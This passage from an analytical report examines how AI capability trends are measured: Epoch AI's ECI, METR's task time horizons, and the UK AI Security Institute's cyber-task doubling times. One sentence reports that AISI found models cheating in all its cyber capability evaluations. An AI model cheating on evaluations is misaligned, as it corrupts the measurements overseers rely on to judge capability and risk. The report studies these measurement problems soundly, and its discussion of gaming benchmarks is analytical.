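Taken at face value, the ECI result would rule out the most popular explanation for the speed-up, which is the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the ECI's best estimate for the date of the speed-up and more than three weeks after the end of the 90% range.

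The method may have moved the date, however. Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, so its curve could bend but not jump. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line on the day the first reasoning models came out. Extended backwards, it meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. A curve that can't jump has to steepen early to reach the higher level in time. So even if the only change was a jump in September 2024, the fitted bend would tend to fall between February and September, as the April date does.

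There is also evidence of a change before the autumn of 2024 from models that don't reason at length. In Epoch AI's data, the non-reasoning frontier rose by only 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11.1 points in the following year, up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Several of those gains came before September 2024.

This doesn't show in the published slope for non-reasoning models, which is 6 points a year. That slope depends heavily on GPT-4. Without GPT-4 it is 10.8 points a year, while removing any one of the other nine models leaves it between 5.8 and 6.4. GPT-4 has such a strong effect because it came out almost a year before the next model in the fit. Its score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1.

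An analyst can therefore describe 2024 in at least two ways. Progress may have been slow until reasoning models arrived and then become much faster, which would suggest that the cause was written-out reasoning and the computation it uses. Or progress may have picked up early in the year, after a quiet 2023, with reasoning models adding a jump and a smaller increase in speed. In that case, the causes could include anything developers changed in the models they released from early 2024 on, including heavier use of reinforcement learning.

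More precise dating might not identify the cause of the speed-up, because these changes came within months of each other and companies adopted them at different times. Anthropic, for example, may have gone through the same speed-up later than OpenAI. Testing the cause would require pairs of models that differ in only one of these respects, and public release data contain few such pairs.

### Could the measures share a flaw?

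METR's horizons and the ECI both accelerated in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* concedes that METR's result might be an artefact of its tasks, because they are all coding tasks and AI companies concentrate on coding, so it uses the ECI as an independent check. The ECI is a weaker check than it seems if it has the same bias.

Epoch AI cautions that the three metrics that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers have tried to improve. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check whether an answer is correct. Work that is harder to check, such as judging whether an argument is sound, may not have sped up as much. If so, the acceleration was real but narrower than a general index suggests.

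The scales themselves could also have produced the apparent speed-up. If the newer benchmarks in the ECI contain more of the multi-step problems on which reasoning models do well, then the index increasingly measures what those models are best at as newer benchmarks replace older ones at the frontier. Its slope can then rise even if a balanced set of problems would have shown steady progress.

METR's suite has a similar boundary between very short tasks, mostly single decisions, and longer ones that require a series of actions. Kwa and colleagues noticed that success rates jumped at this boundary instead of following the fitted curve. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady improvement could look like an acceleration once models begin to solve them.

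Their own early analysis provides some evidence against this, although it rested on very few models. The faster doubling among the 2024 models still appeared when they used only the longer tasks, which removed the seam. WeirdML V2 provides little evidence either way. Its straight line could mean that the acceleration disappears on a benchmark whose content stays the same, but its unusual limits and sparse early data could explain the line equally well.

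Answering the objection would require results from models released both before and after 2024 on problems outside programming and mathematics, preferably ones that people have to grade. Epoch AI says the main limit on its analysis is the shortage of benchmarks that cover such a wide range of releases.

### Whether the faster pace has lasted

We can use later models to check whether the index kept rising at the faster rate. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, reasoning models had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. This slope depends much less on any single model than the slope for non-reasoning models does. It stays between 13.8 and 14.6 points a year when any one of its 13 models is left out.

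The change of slope also passes a simple forecasting test. A line through the nine reasoning models that set records by the end of 2025 rises by 13.1 ECI points a year. Four more set records in the first half of 2026. GPT-5.3 Codex was on this line, and the other three were between 1.3 and 2.7 points above it. So by June 2026 the ECI showed no sign of the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* had forecast, though that forecast concerned time horizons and extended into 2027.

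If there had been a jump without a change of slope, the distance between the new models and the old trend would stay the same. The table gives this distance in ECI points for five of the record-setting reasoning models, measured first from the line through all ten non-reasoning models and then from the line that leaves out GPT-4.

| Model | Release | ECI | Above the old line | Above the old line without GPT-4 |
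|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 11.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 14.5 | 9.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 18.8 | 11.4 |

When the old line is fitted to all ten models, the distance from it more than doubled between o1 and Claude Fable 5, which is hard to reconcile with a one-off jump. Without GPT-4 in the fit, the distance still grew, but by only about 4 points in 18 months, and most of it was already there by the end of 2024. The slope ratio is 2.2 with GPT-4 and 1.3 without it. Epoch AI's earlier fit, which also used data from before GPT-4, had a slope of 8.3 points a year before the break, which would put the ratio at about 1.7.

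The current pace is thus better established than the old one. In March 2025, the evidence for a speed-up rested on too few recent models to support more than a suspicion, but more have since been released. The remaining uncertainty about the size of the change comes mostly from 2023, when few models set records, and new releases will not reduce it.

Fitting the trend only to record-setting models can also delay the discovery of a slowdown, because a model that fails to set a record adds no data point. No model in Epoch AI's September data beat Claude Fable 5 in the two months after its release. By 13 August 2026 the trend line had reached 164.5, two points above the best score. That difference was still within the 90% prediction interval, and gaps this long between records had occurred before, but the fitted slope of 14 points a year does not reflect the two months without a record.

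For mid-November 2026, the same trend predicts a score of 168 for the next record-setting model, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174. The interval spans eight months of progress at the current rate, so a single new model would have to score far from the trend to be surprising. Globaia, a website that charts the index, gives 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, which would be at the top of the range. But its chart may not be on the same scale as the September data, since it puts GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126 and Epoch AI re-estimates all scores as it adds models. Globaia leaves open whether the rise is a one-off or the start of a steeper climb.

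## METR's longest tasks: few timed humans and uncertain task lengths

By late 2025, the best models could do many of the longest tasks in METR's suite. Their time horizons therefore depended heavily on how long those tasks take people, and METR had timed people on only a few of them.

### How METR sets a task's length

Most of METR's tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST, its collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Contractors attempted these tasks in the same computing environment as the models. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other contractors. Kwa and colleagues discarded more than a third of the attempts because they failed or had other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. They used the geometric mean of the remaining times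 as each task's length because it predicted the models' success better than the ordinary mean did. For example, times of 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours.

Discarding failed attempts tends to make long tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four contractors would need 4, 6, 9 and 14 hours to finish a task. METR paid for at most eight hours, so only the first two would succeed. The geometric mean of their times is 4.9 hours, compared with 7.4 for all four contractors. The pay scheme made this worse, since a stuck contractor could earn more by giving up early and starting another task. On many of the longer tasks, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues therefore expected their estimates of these tasks' lengths to be too low, which would mean that METR may have underestimated the pace of progress.

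Kwa and colleagues still had a reason to discard failures. Many contractors failed because they lacked the right expertise, got bored or were interrupted, none of which shows how hard a task is for a model. When the researchers applied the time-horizon method to the contractors, they got a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, which they considered artificially low.

When a task has no successful baseline, researchers estimate its length from evidence such as the time a colleague needed when checking the task, or the times for similar tasks. In RE-Bench, a small set of research-engineering problems in machine learning, contractors had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR set the task length at eight hours and used the contractors' average score as the pass mark.

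Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that all this rests on a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. The contractors were unusual, since most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. If they were faster than typical engineers by the same factor on every task, the horizons would be too short but the doubling time would still be right. The small sample is a bigger problem for the trend, because the length of a long task may come from timing only one or two people, or from an estimate made without timing anyone.

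### More long tasks, fewer of them timed

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite, TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1. METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had not passed its quality checks in time for the 2025 paper, removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others, giving half of those a new length. The suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks. Tasks of eight hours or more increased from 14 to 31, but those with human baselines fell from six to five. Researchers had estimated the lengths of the other 26.

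Even these five tasks may lack measured completion times. TH1.1 contains exactly five RE-Bench tasks, and if these are the five that METR counted, every longer task in the suite has an estimated length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that only 29% of the lengths across the whole suite are expert values.

The larger suite, which has more long tasks, narrowed the published intervals. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon in TH1 to 2.3 times in TH1.1. But METR's bootstrap does not account for how few of the added long tasks have human completion times.

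The revision also changed the trend. The table gives doubling times in days.

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The trend from 2019 hardly moved, partly because METR kept the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of re-measuring them. The shorter trends became steeper because re-measuring lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. For example, the horizon fell 35% for the first version of GPT-4 but rose 29% for o3 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5.

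This effect can be strong. GPT-5 came out 640 days after the November 2023 version of GPT-4. In TH1, GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes and GPT-4's was 8.5 minutes, a difference of 4.0 doublings, which implies a doubling time of 159 days. In TH1.1, the horizons were 214 and 3.6 minutes, a difference of 5.9 doublings, which implies a doubling time of 109 days.

Neither model had changed, but tasks of a given length can be harder or easier for models in one suite than in another. GPT-4's horizon falls if the added ten-minute tasks are harder than the old ones, and GPT-5's rises if the added four-hour tasks are easier than the old ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It had also switched evaluation software, but when it ran three models on the new suite with both the old and new software,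 the horizons barely differed.

### How noisy the lengths are

In March 2026 METR estimated the error in its task lengths. For tasks that several people had completed, it measured how much their times differed. To check researchers' estimates, it compared them with contractors' times on tasks where the estimate was made before any contractor had succeeded.

METR treated the errors as factors that multiply the true length, and assumed that the logarithms of these factors are normally distributed. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm was 0.78 for a single human time and 1.05 for an estimate. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean, so 80% of errors fall within a factor of exp(1.28 × 0.78) = 2.7 for a single human time and exp(1.28 × 1.05) = 3.8 for an estimate. METR rounds these factors to 3 and 4. A task with an estimated length of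 16 hours could therefore easily take either 4 hours or more than two days of continuous work.

Averaging three successful baselines reduces the standard deviation to 0.78/√3 = 0.45, which puts 80% of estimated lengths within a factor of 1.8 of the truth. This assumes that the three people's errors are independent. If confusing instructions slowed all of them down, averaging would not remove the delay.

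METR could check its estimates only on tasks that someone went on to complete. Most of the longest tasks have no successful baseline, so the figure for estimates may overstate or understate its researchers' accuracy on those. Checking more completed tasks would not show which.

### Why the longest labels are probably too long

Even if errors in estimating task length are equally likely to be too high or too low, the longest labels will tend to be overestimates. Some of the tasks with these labels may be medium-length tasks that someone overestimated, and a suite with many more medium tasks than long ones has many more chances for this to happen.

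In a hypothetical suite of 40 tasks that truly take 4 hours and 10 that take 16, the noise in researchers' estimates would make a 4-hour task about 42% as likely as a 16-hour task to be labelled 16 hours. Since there are four times as many 4-hour tasks, about 63% of the tasks labelled 16 hours would really take 4. If each task had three baselines instead of an estimate, the share would be about 3%.

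METR therefore believes that it has overestimated the lengths of most of its longest tasks. Kwa and colleagues had expected underestimates, because people who would have needed longest tend to fail, and their times are not counted. Both effects are real, but leaving out failures directly affects only tasks with timed successes. In TH1.1, at most five of the 31 longest tasks have these, so overestimation is probably the larger problem now, though researchers may also have based some estimates on similar tasks whose measured times were too short.

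Noise in the task lengths also flattens the fitted curve, because it places some easy tasks among the long ones and some hard tasks among the short ones, which makes success seem to depend less on length. For a model whose 50% point is in the middle of the suite's range, failures on longer tasks keep that point roughly in place. Claude Opus 4.6 had few longer tasks to fail, because the suite stops at 30 hours. Its flatter curve therefore crosses 50% at a much longer task length, while its 80% horizon becomes shorter.

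### Estimating a horizon without the noise

METR tried to correct for this with SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). This method adds more noise to the data, measures how the result changes, and extrapolates backwards to estimate the result without noise.

METR added noise to the task lengths in proportion to what it thought they already contained. With λ as the amount of extra noise, λ = 1 adds as much variance as is already there. For each value of λ, METR created 200 versions of the data and recalculated every model's horizon. It then fitted this curve:

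horizon with extra noise / published horizon = exp(βλ)

Setting λ to −1 takes away as much noise as the data started with, so the corrected horizon is the published one times exp(−β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. That corresponds to a β of about 0.45, meaning that doubling the noise variance raised the horizon by an average of 57%. At λ = 1, the middle 95% of individual simulations ranged from no change to a 150% increase. METR's best guess for frontier models was a reduction of around 30%, but it could not rule out anything between 0% and 60%.

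The correction also depends on a curve below λ = 0, where there are no data to check it against, so the correction is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size. METR's most useful finding for judging trends was that noise in the task lengths had little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, which means the bias begins with the same models that people examine for signs of acceleration.

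### Other choices that change the latest horizon

METR also tried the simpler remedy of capping all task lengths at eight hours. This lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. Some horizons still exceeded eight hours, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't be the main reason for the high values. But the cap doesn't correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task labeled as six hours.

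The shape of the curve matters more. METR tried curves that are less sensitive to failures on very short tasks, methods that follow the observed success rates without assuming a formula, and a version in which all models share one slope. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods, and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. METR had also just corrected its own mistake, a penalty term that made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected those of older models less.

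METR compared the curves using leave-one-family-out validation. For each model and each family of similar tasks, it refitted the curve without that model's attempts on the family, predicted the missing results and measured the error. It left out whole families because a model's result on one task reveals a lot about its results on near-copies. The logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best on both of METR's error measures. With that curve, the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is a little over eight hours. The validation only weakly supports that estimate, because most of the tasks it averages over are far shorter than eight hours.

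The estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes on private tasks alone, mostly because this excludes four public RE-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0–50% of attempts on these four tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model is also good at other program-optimisation problems, so its results on the four tasks may well be genuine.

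The next table collects these results for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column gives the distance from the published horizon in doublings.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | Doublings below published |
|---|---|---|
| Published method | 11 h 59 min | – |
| Lengths capped at 8 hours | 10 to 11 h | about 0.2 |
| Shared slope | about 8 h 20 min | 0.5 |
| SIMEX | 7 h 38 min | 0.65 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 0.7 |
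| SIMEX, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min | 1.2 |

All of these values are inside the published interval, which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives as 5 to 66 hours, but they are all on the same side of the estimate. A reader who treats the interval as ordinary scatter would expect corrections to go up about as often as down.

### What this does to a trend

The estimated doubling time does not change if every task length is off by the same factor, but overestimating only the longest tasks makes the trend look steeper than it is.

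If the newest model's true horizon is 30% shorter than its published one, the published figure is too high by log2(1/0.7), or about half a doubling. In a series of eight models spread evenly over two years, with horizons that double every four months, correcting the last model's horizon changes the fitted doubling time from 4.0 to 4.2 months, which is too small a change to warrant revising a forecast.

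Over a shorter period, the same error changes the estimated doubling time much more. The four 2025 models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 gave a doubling time of about 120 days. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon alone were 30% shorter, the doubling time would be 152 days.

The effect is largest when judging whether the latest model is a jump. Lee points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. With a doubling time of four months, the trend predicted half a doubling in that period, so the increase was half a doubling more than expected. A 30% correction to the Opus 4.6 estimate would remove almost exactly that excess. GPT-5.2 was also near the end of the suite, and its estimate might need some correction too, which would restore part of the gap. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration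 of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

Underestimating how long short tasks take can also steepen a trend. Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs for which annotators had estimated how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. Horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues then timed contractors on four repairs labelled as taking less than 15 minutes, and the geometric mean of their times was 33 minutes. Two repairs labelled as one to four hours took about as long as expected. Because the labels were too short only for the easy repairs, the older models' horizons came out too low. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes.

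### Is the trend built into the method?

*How to game the METR plot*, an essay from late 2025, points out that TH1 had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that frontier models' horizons moved through that year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours but completed none of the six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. METR had also published descriptions of HCAST tasks, so a developer could raise its models' horizons, on purpose or not, by training on security and machine-learning problems.

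The essay also argues that the steady exponential trend follows almost automatically from the method. It reproduced the same trend using only each model's overall success rate, the distribution of task lengths and a logistic curve with a fixed slope, without information about which tasks each model had solved.

Simple arithmetic partly supports this. From one second to 30 hours is nearly 17 doublings. If tasks were spread evenly across those doublings and a model solved every task shorter than its horizon, each additional six percentage points of overall success would double the horizon. The horizon would then be little more than the success rate on another scale. But this conversion doesn't determine when models improve. If success rates hadn't risen in 2025, horizons wouldn't have risen either. A METR employee made a similar point in the comments. He fitted a different curve, still found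 exponential growth, and attributed it to tasks spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and scores that had risen at a roughly constant rate.

The shortage of tasks is a more serious problem. Fourteen tasks over two doublings is seven per doubling, so in the same simplified picture one extra success raises the horizon by about 10% and two raise it by about 22%. One or two lucky successes can't explain all of the growth in 2025, when the best horizon in TH1.1 rose by 2.4 doublings, but heavy training on a topic that covers most of the tasks in the range might explain much of it.

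METR's later data support some of these criticisms. Growth was still exponential on the enlarged suite, so the trend did not depend on those 14 tasks. But GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, which confirms that individual horizons from the small suite were fragile. The essay also warned that success on a few eight-hour RE-Bench tasks could raise a horizon sharply, and this happened two months later with Claude Opus 4.6.

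The new suite is a poor test of whether developers had focused on the topics that METR measures, because all 73 added tasks came from HCAST. Removing the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, so training on published solutions probably did not inflate them much. But training on similar security problems would improve results on the private tasks too, so this check helps only a little.

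### Refits without the logistic curve

Other researchers have refitted METR's data with fewer assumptions about the curve. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) uses isotonic regression, which assumes only that success does not rise as tasks get longer. For 18 models from March 2023 to December 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 130 days under the isotonic fit, compared with 121 days under the logistic one. The isotonic curves also predicted held-out results slightly better. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* used local regressions and found a similar trend, but with wider intervals because each horizon estimate used only tasks of about that length.

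The refits differ much more for individual models. The table shows Gulyas's isotonic 50% horizons next to his alternative measure, which summarises the whole success curve instead of just the point where it crosses 50%.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Whole-curve measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 h | 1.8 h |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.8 h | 2.6 h |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2.0 h | 3.5 h |
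| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3.7 h | 3.8 h |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6.2 h | 4.4 h |

The 50% horizon barely rose for seven months, then tripled in a little over three weeks. The whole-curve measure, which uses the same attempts at the same tasks, doubled about once in the seven months and rose much less at the end. A sharp fall in success rates near two hours would produce this pattern, because models could improve on shorter tasks while their success rate still crossed 50% at the same task length, until they also improved on the tasks near two hours. METR's logistic curves smooth this into a steadier rise from o3 through GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5. The choice of curve therefore has little effect on the doubling time over nearly three years, but it does affect whether late 2025 appears to contain a jump.

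Nguyen and Fithian found another such stretch at shorter lengths. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks is for models, then compared this difficulty with human time. Difficulty rises fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This fits Gulyas's figures for 2024, in which the isotonic 50% horizon rose from 1.6 minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March to 46.5 minutes for o1-preview in September, nearly five doublings in six months.

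This does not explain away the 2024 speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's straight-line assumption had largely smoothed over the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their curves predicted held-out data better than the logistic curve on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

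They also found that running a model many times on the same task adds less information than it seems to. If attempts were independent, all of a model's attempts at a task would have had the same result in about 60% of cases, but this happened in 83%. More attempts at the 31 longest tasks would therefore do little to make up for the small number of tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with human time on tasks longer than METR's current ones. If 60-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for models than 20-hour ones, a small improvement would triple the measured horizon and look like a jump. Frontier models have since reached the end of METR's range of task lengths, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes them as getting harder to measure. Longer tasks would also be more expensive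 to time, so researchers would probably have to estimate even more of the lengths.

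## The UK AI Security Institute's doubling time for cyber tasks

AISI's trend for cyber tasks depends on even fewer long tasks than METR's does. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did far better than either trend predicted.

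The two doubling-time estimates lead to very different forecasts. AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take another 4.9 doublings, or 39 months if horizons double every 8 months and 23 months if they double every 4.7.

### How AISI measures cyber horizons

AISI tests models on what it calls a narrow suite of practice problems. Each is a self-contained computer system with a security weakness, and the model passes if it exploits the weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The suite covers only some of the skills needed for real attacks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used 71 of these tasks, and each model attempted every task five times.

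AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then fitted an exponential curve to the 80% horizons of the most capable models at each date.

Each attempt is limited to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model that hasn't found the flag within that limit fails. The doubling time of 4.7 months therefore describes progress under a fixed, fairly small token budget.

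### Why the estimate fell from 8 months to 4.7

AISI did not explain the first revision. New models, a later starting date and changes to the tasks are all possible causes. The choice of success rate can't have caused the revision, because the November estimate was 8 months for both the 50% and 80% horizons.

Several strong models came out around that time. McFadyen and colleagues list five on the cyber suite with release dates between November 2025 and February 2026: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.2 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The November estimate could have included at most the first two.

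The starting date may also have changed. The February estimate covers the period since reasoning models emerged in late 2024, but AISI has been testing models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which gave a doubling time of eight months for some areas. If the November fit included models from before the reasoning era, leaving them out would have shortened the doubling time without any new data. The choice of period made a large difference in a study by Lyptus Research, which found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

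There is less evidence about the tasks. AISI analysed 71 tasks in the paper by McFadyen and colleagues and 78 in a later post, but both analyses came after the February revision.

### What the leave-one-out range supports

When AISI left out each model in turn, the pre-Mythos doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the February trend did not depend on any one model. No single new model was responsible for most of the revision either, because leaving it out would have moved the doubling time back towards 8 months.

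Several new models together could still have been responsible, because leaving out one model at a time can hide the influence of a group. Suppose six models came out in months 0, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 12 and lay exactly on a trend with a doubling time of 8 months. Five more followed in months 14, 14, 15, 17 and 17, roughly the spacing of the five releases above. If each of these five had 2.3 times the horizon predicted by the old trend, a line fitted through all eleven models would have a doubling time of 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model would give between 4.3 and 4.8 months, a narrower range than AISI's, but leaving out all five newer models would give 8 months.

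In this invented series, the five new models are above the earlier trend because of a one-off jump, and the slope of the trend never changed. The leave-one-out range can therefore be narrow after a one-off jump, even when the fitted line suggests that the pace has almost doubled.

The range also excludes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so it can't show whether the even faster progress of April 2026 will last. These two models came from different companies, which makes a quirk of one model a poor explanation for that progress. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that GPT-5.5's results suggest the recent gains are not limited to a single model family.

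But both models attempted the same tasks, so any error in the labels of the long tasks would affect both results. Cheating could also affect both. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If newer models cheat more often and reviewers miss some of it, the measured trend will be steeper than the true one.

### Six long tasks and no upper limit

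AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. AISI has only a few human timings for these six, and noise in estimates of task length tends to make the longest estimates too high. With the token limit in place, Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five in every attempt, and the sixth in every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

A logistic curve can't put an upper limit on the horizon of a model that never fails a long task. Suppose all six tasks take ten hours and b, the steepness of the curve, is 1. The odds of success on a task of t hours are then four times the 80% horizon divided by t. The table shows the probability of a perfect record for models with different 80% horizons. The middle column treats each task as a single trial, and the last column treats five attempts at each task as 30 independent trials.

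| 80% horizon | Chance of passing six trials | Chance of passing 30 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 26% | 0.1% |
| 20 hours | 49% | 3% |
| 40 hours | 70% | 16% |
| 80 hours | 83% | 40% |
| 160 hours | 91% | 63% |

The true amount of information is somewhere between the two columns, because a model's attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. In both columns, a longer horizon makes the perfect record more likely, so the results can be evidence against short horizons but can't show that any horizon is too long.

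AISI fits its curve to all the tasks, including shorter ones that the models sometimes fail. Those failures don't provide the missing limit, because the curve falls only if failures become more common as tasks get longer. If a model fails a few short tasks and no long ones, the best-fitting curve may be flat or even rise with task length. If such a curve starts above 80% success, it never falls to 80%, so the model has no 80% horizon.

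GPT-5.5 has failures on only one of the longest tasks, and that task helps the fitted curve estimate where the model's success rate falls. AISI calculates its intervals by resampling the tasks and attempts 1,000 times. With about 70 tasks, a simple resample omits any given task about 37% of the time. When it omits this one, GPT-5.5, like Mythos Preview, has no failures on the longest tasks, which helps explain why AISI's upper error bars for both models are so large.

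The ceiling also makes it hard to tell a one-off jump from a change of slope by waiting for another model. The two explanations imply different time horizons for that model, but both imply a perfect score on these six tasks.

### What the token limit does to the trend

AISI keeps the limit partly because, without it, the newest models fail too rarely for AISI to fit the curve it needs to calculate horizons.

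The token limit makes models fail some tasks they could otherwise complete, mainly long ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, compares the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt at each task with the time a skilled person needs. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. A fixed limit therefore stops models on the longest tasks first, so success falls with task length, as the logistic curve requires. But the measured horizon then depends partly on the limit.

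The token limit can distort comparisons between older and newer models in either direction. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally needed fewer tokens for the cyber tasks they could solve. A model can therefore reach a longer horizon under the limit just by using fewer tokens, even if it can't solve anything its predecessor couldn't solve with more. Some of Mythos Preview's lead may come from this efficiency, since it solved tasks of eight hours or more on a token budget that AISI's rule of thumb would associate with much shorter tasks.

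However, the limit holds newer models back more. Earlier models tended to get stuck, so a larger budget mostly just cost more. AISI, working with the security company Irregular, reports that since November 2025 recent models have been able to make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on the cyber suite were still improving at 50 million tokens.

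The second effect seems to have been stronger over the past year. For models released in that period, AISI found that the frontier trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. For example, a trend 60% steeper than one that doubles every 4.7 months would double every 2.9 months. At the frontier, the larger budget raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

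The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the 2-hour one. It exceeds the longest task in the suite AISI described in May, so it relies on extending the curve beyond the data. AISI used a penalised logistic fit, which favours less extreme curves and so gives a finite estimate even when a model hardly ever fails. For such a model, the strength of the penalty can affect the estimate as much as the results do, so the 60% figure is uncertain too.

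AISI therefore has different rates of progress for the same models and tasks, depending on the budget. The low-budget trend is easier to compare over time and is based on more failures. The high-budget trend is closer to what a well-funded user could achieve, but the suite's tasks are too short to measure it properly.

### How much METR's data add

AISI compared its trend with METR's by fitting METR's 80% horizons for frontier models from o1-preview onwards. This gave a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. METR used different tasks and timed different people, so a few mislabelled tasks at AISI can't explain why both doubling times are between four and five months.

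The two trends are still far from independent. They include many of the same models, and both start in late 2024. METR's suite also includes cybersecurity problems. Both suites use estimated lengths for many tasks and consist largely of work that a computer can check, where progress may have been unusually fast.

METR's data also support the pace before April 2026 much better than they support a break in April. Mythos Preview clearly broke AISI's trend, but it may have departed only slightly from METR's, because adding it shortened METR's doubling time by only 0.2 months. If the earlier fit contained ten models spread evenly from September 2024 to February 2026, that change would put Mythos Preview about half a doubling above the old line. Its time horizon would then be 1.4 times the predicted one, which is well within the factor of two that METR attributes to the choice of tasks.

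The Lyptus Research study is another useful comparison because it used its own ten security experts. Its doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 is somewhat slower than AISI's. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026, had 50% horizons of roughly three hours with a budget of two million tokens. These results make it more credible that progress was fast before Mythos Preview, but they don't show what happened afterwards.

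### Two long exercises and two versions of one model

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. In May 2026 it had two. The Last Ones simulates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on these ranges. Their performance rose with the logarithm of the computing budget, with no sign of levelling off.

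AISI first tested an early checkpoint (a saved version) of Mythos Preview and later a newer one. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the first checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the second in 6 of 10. The second also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

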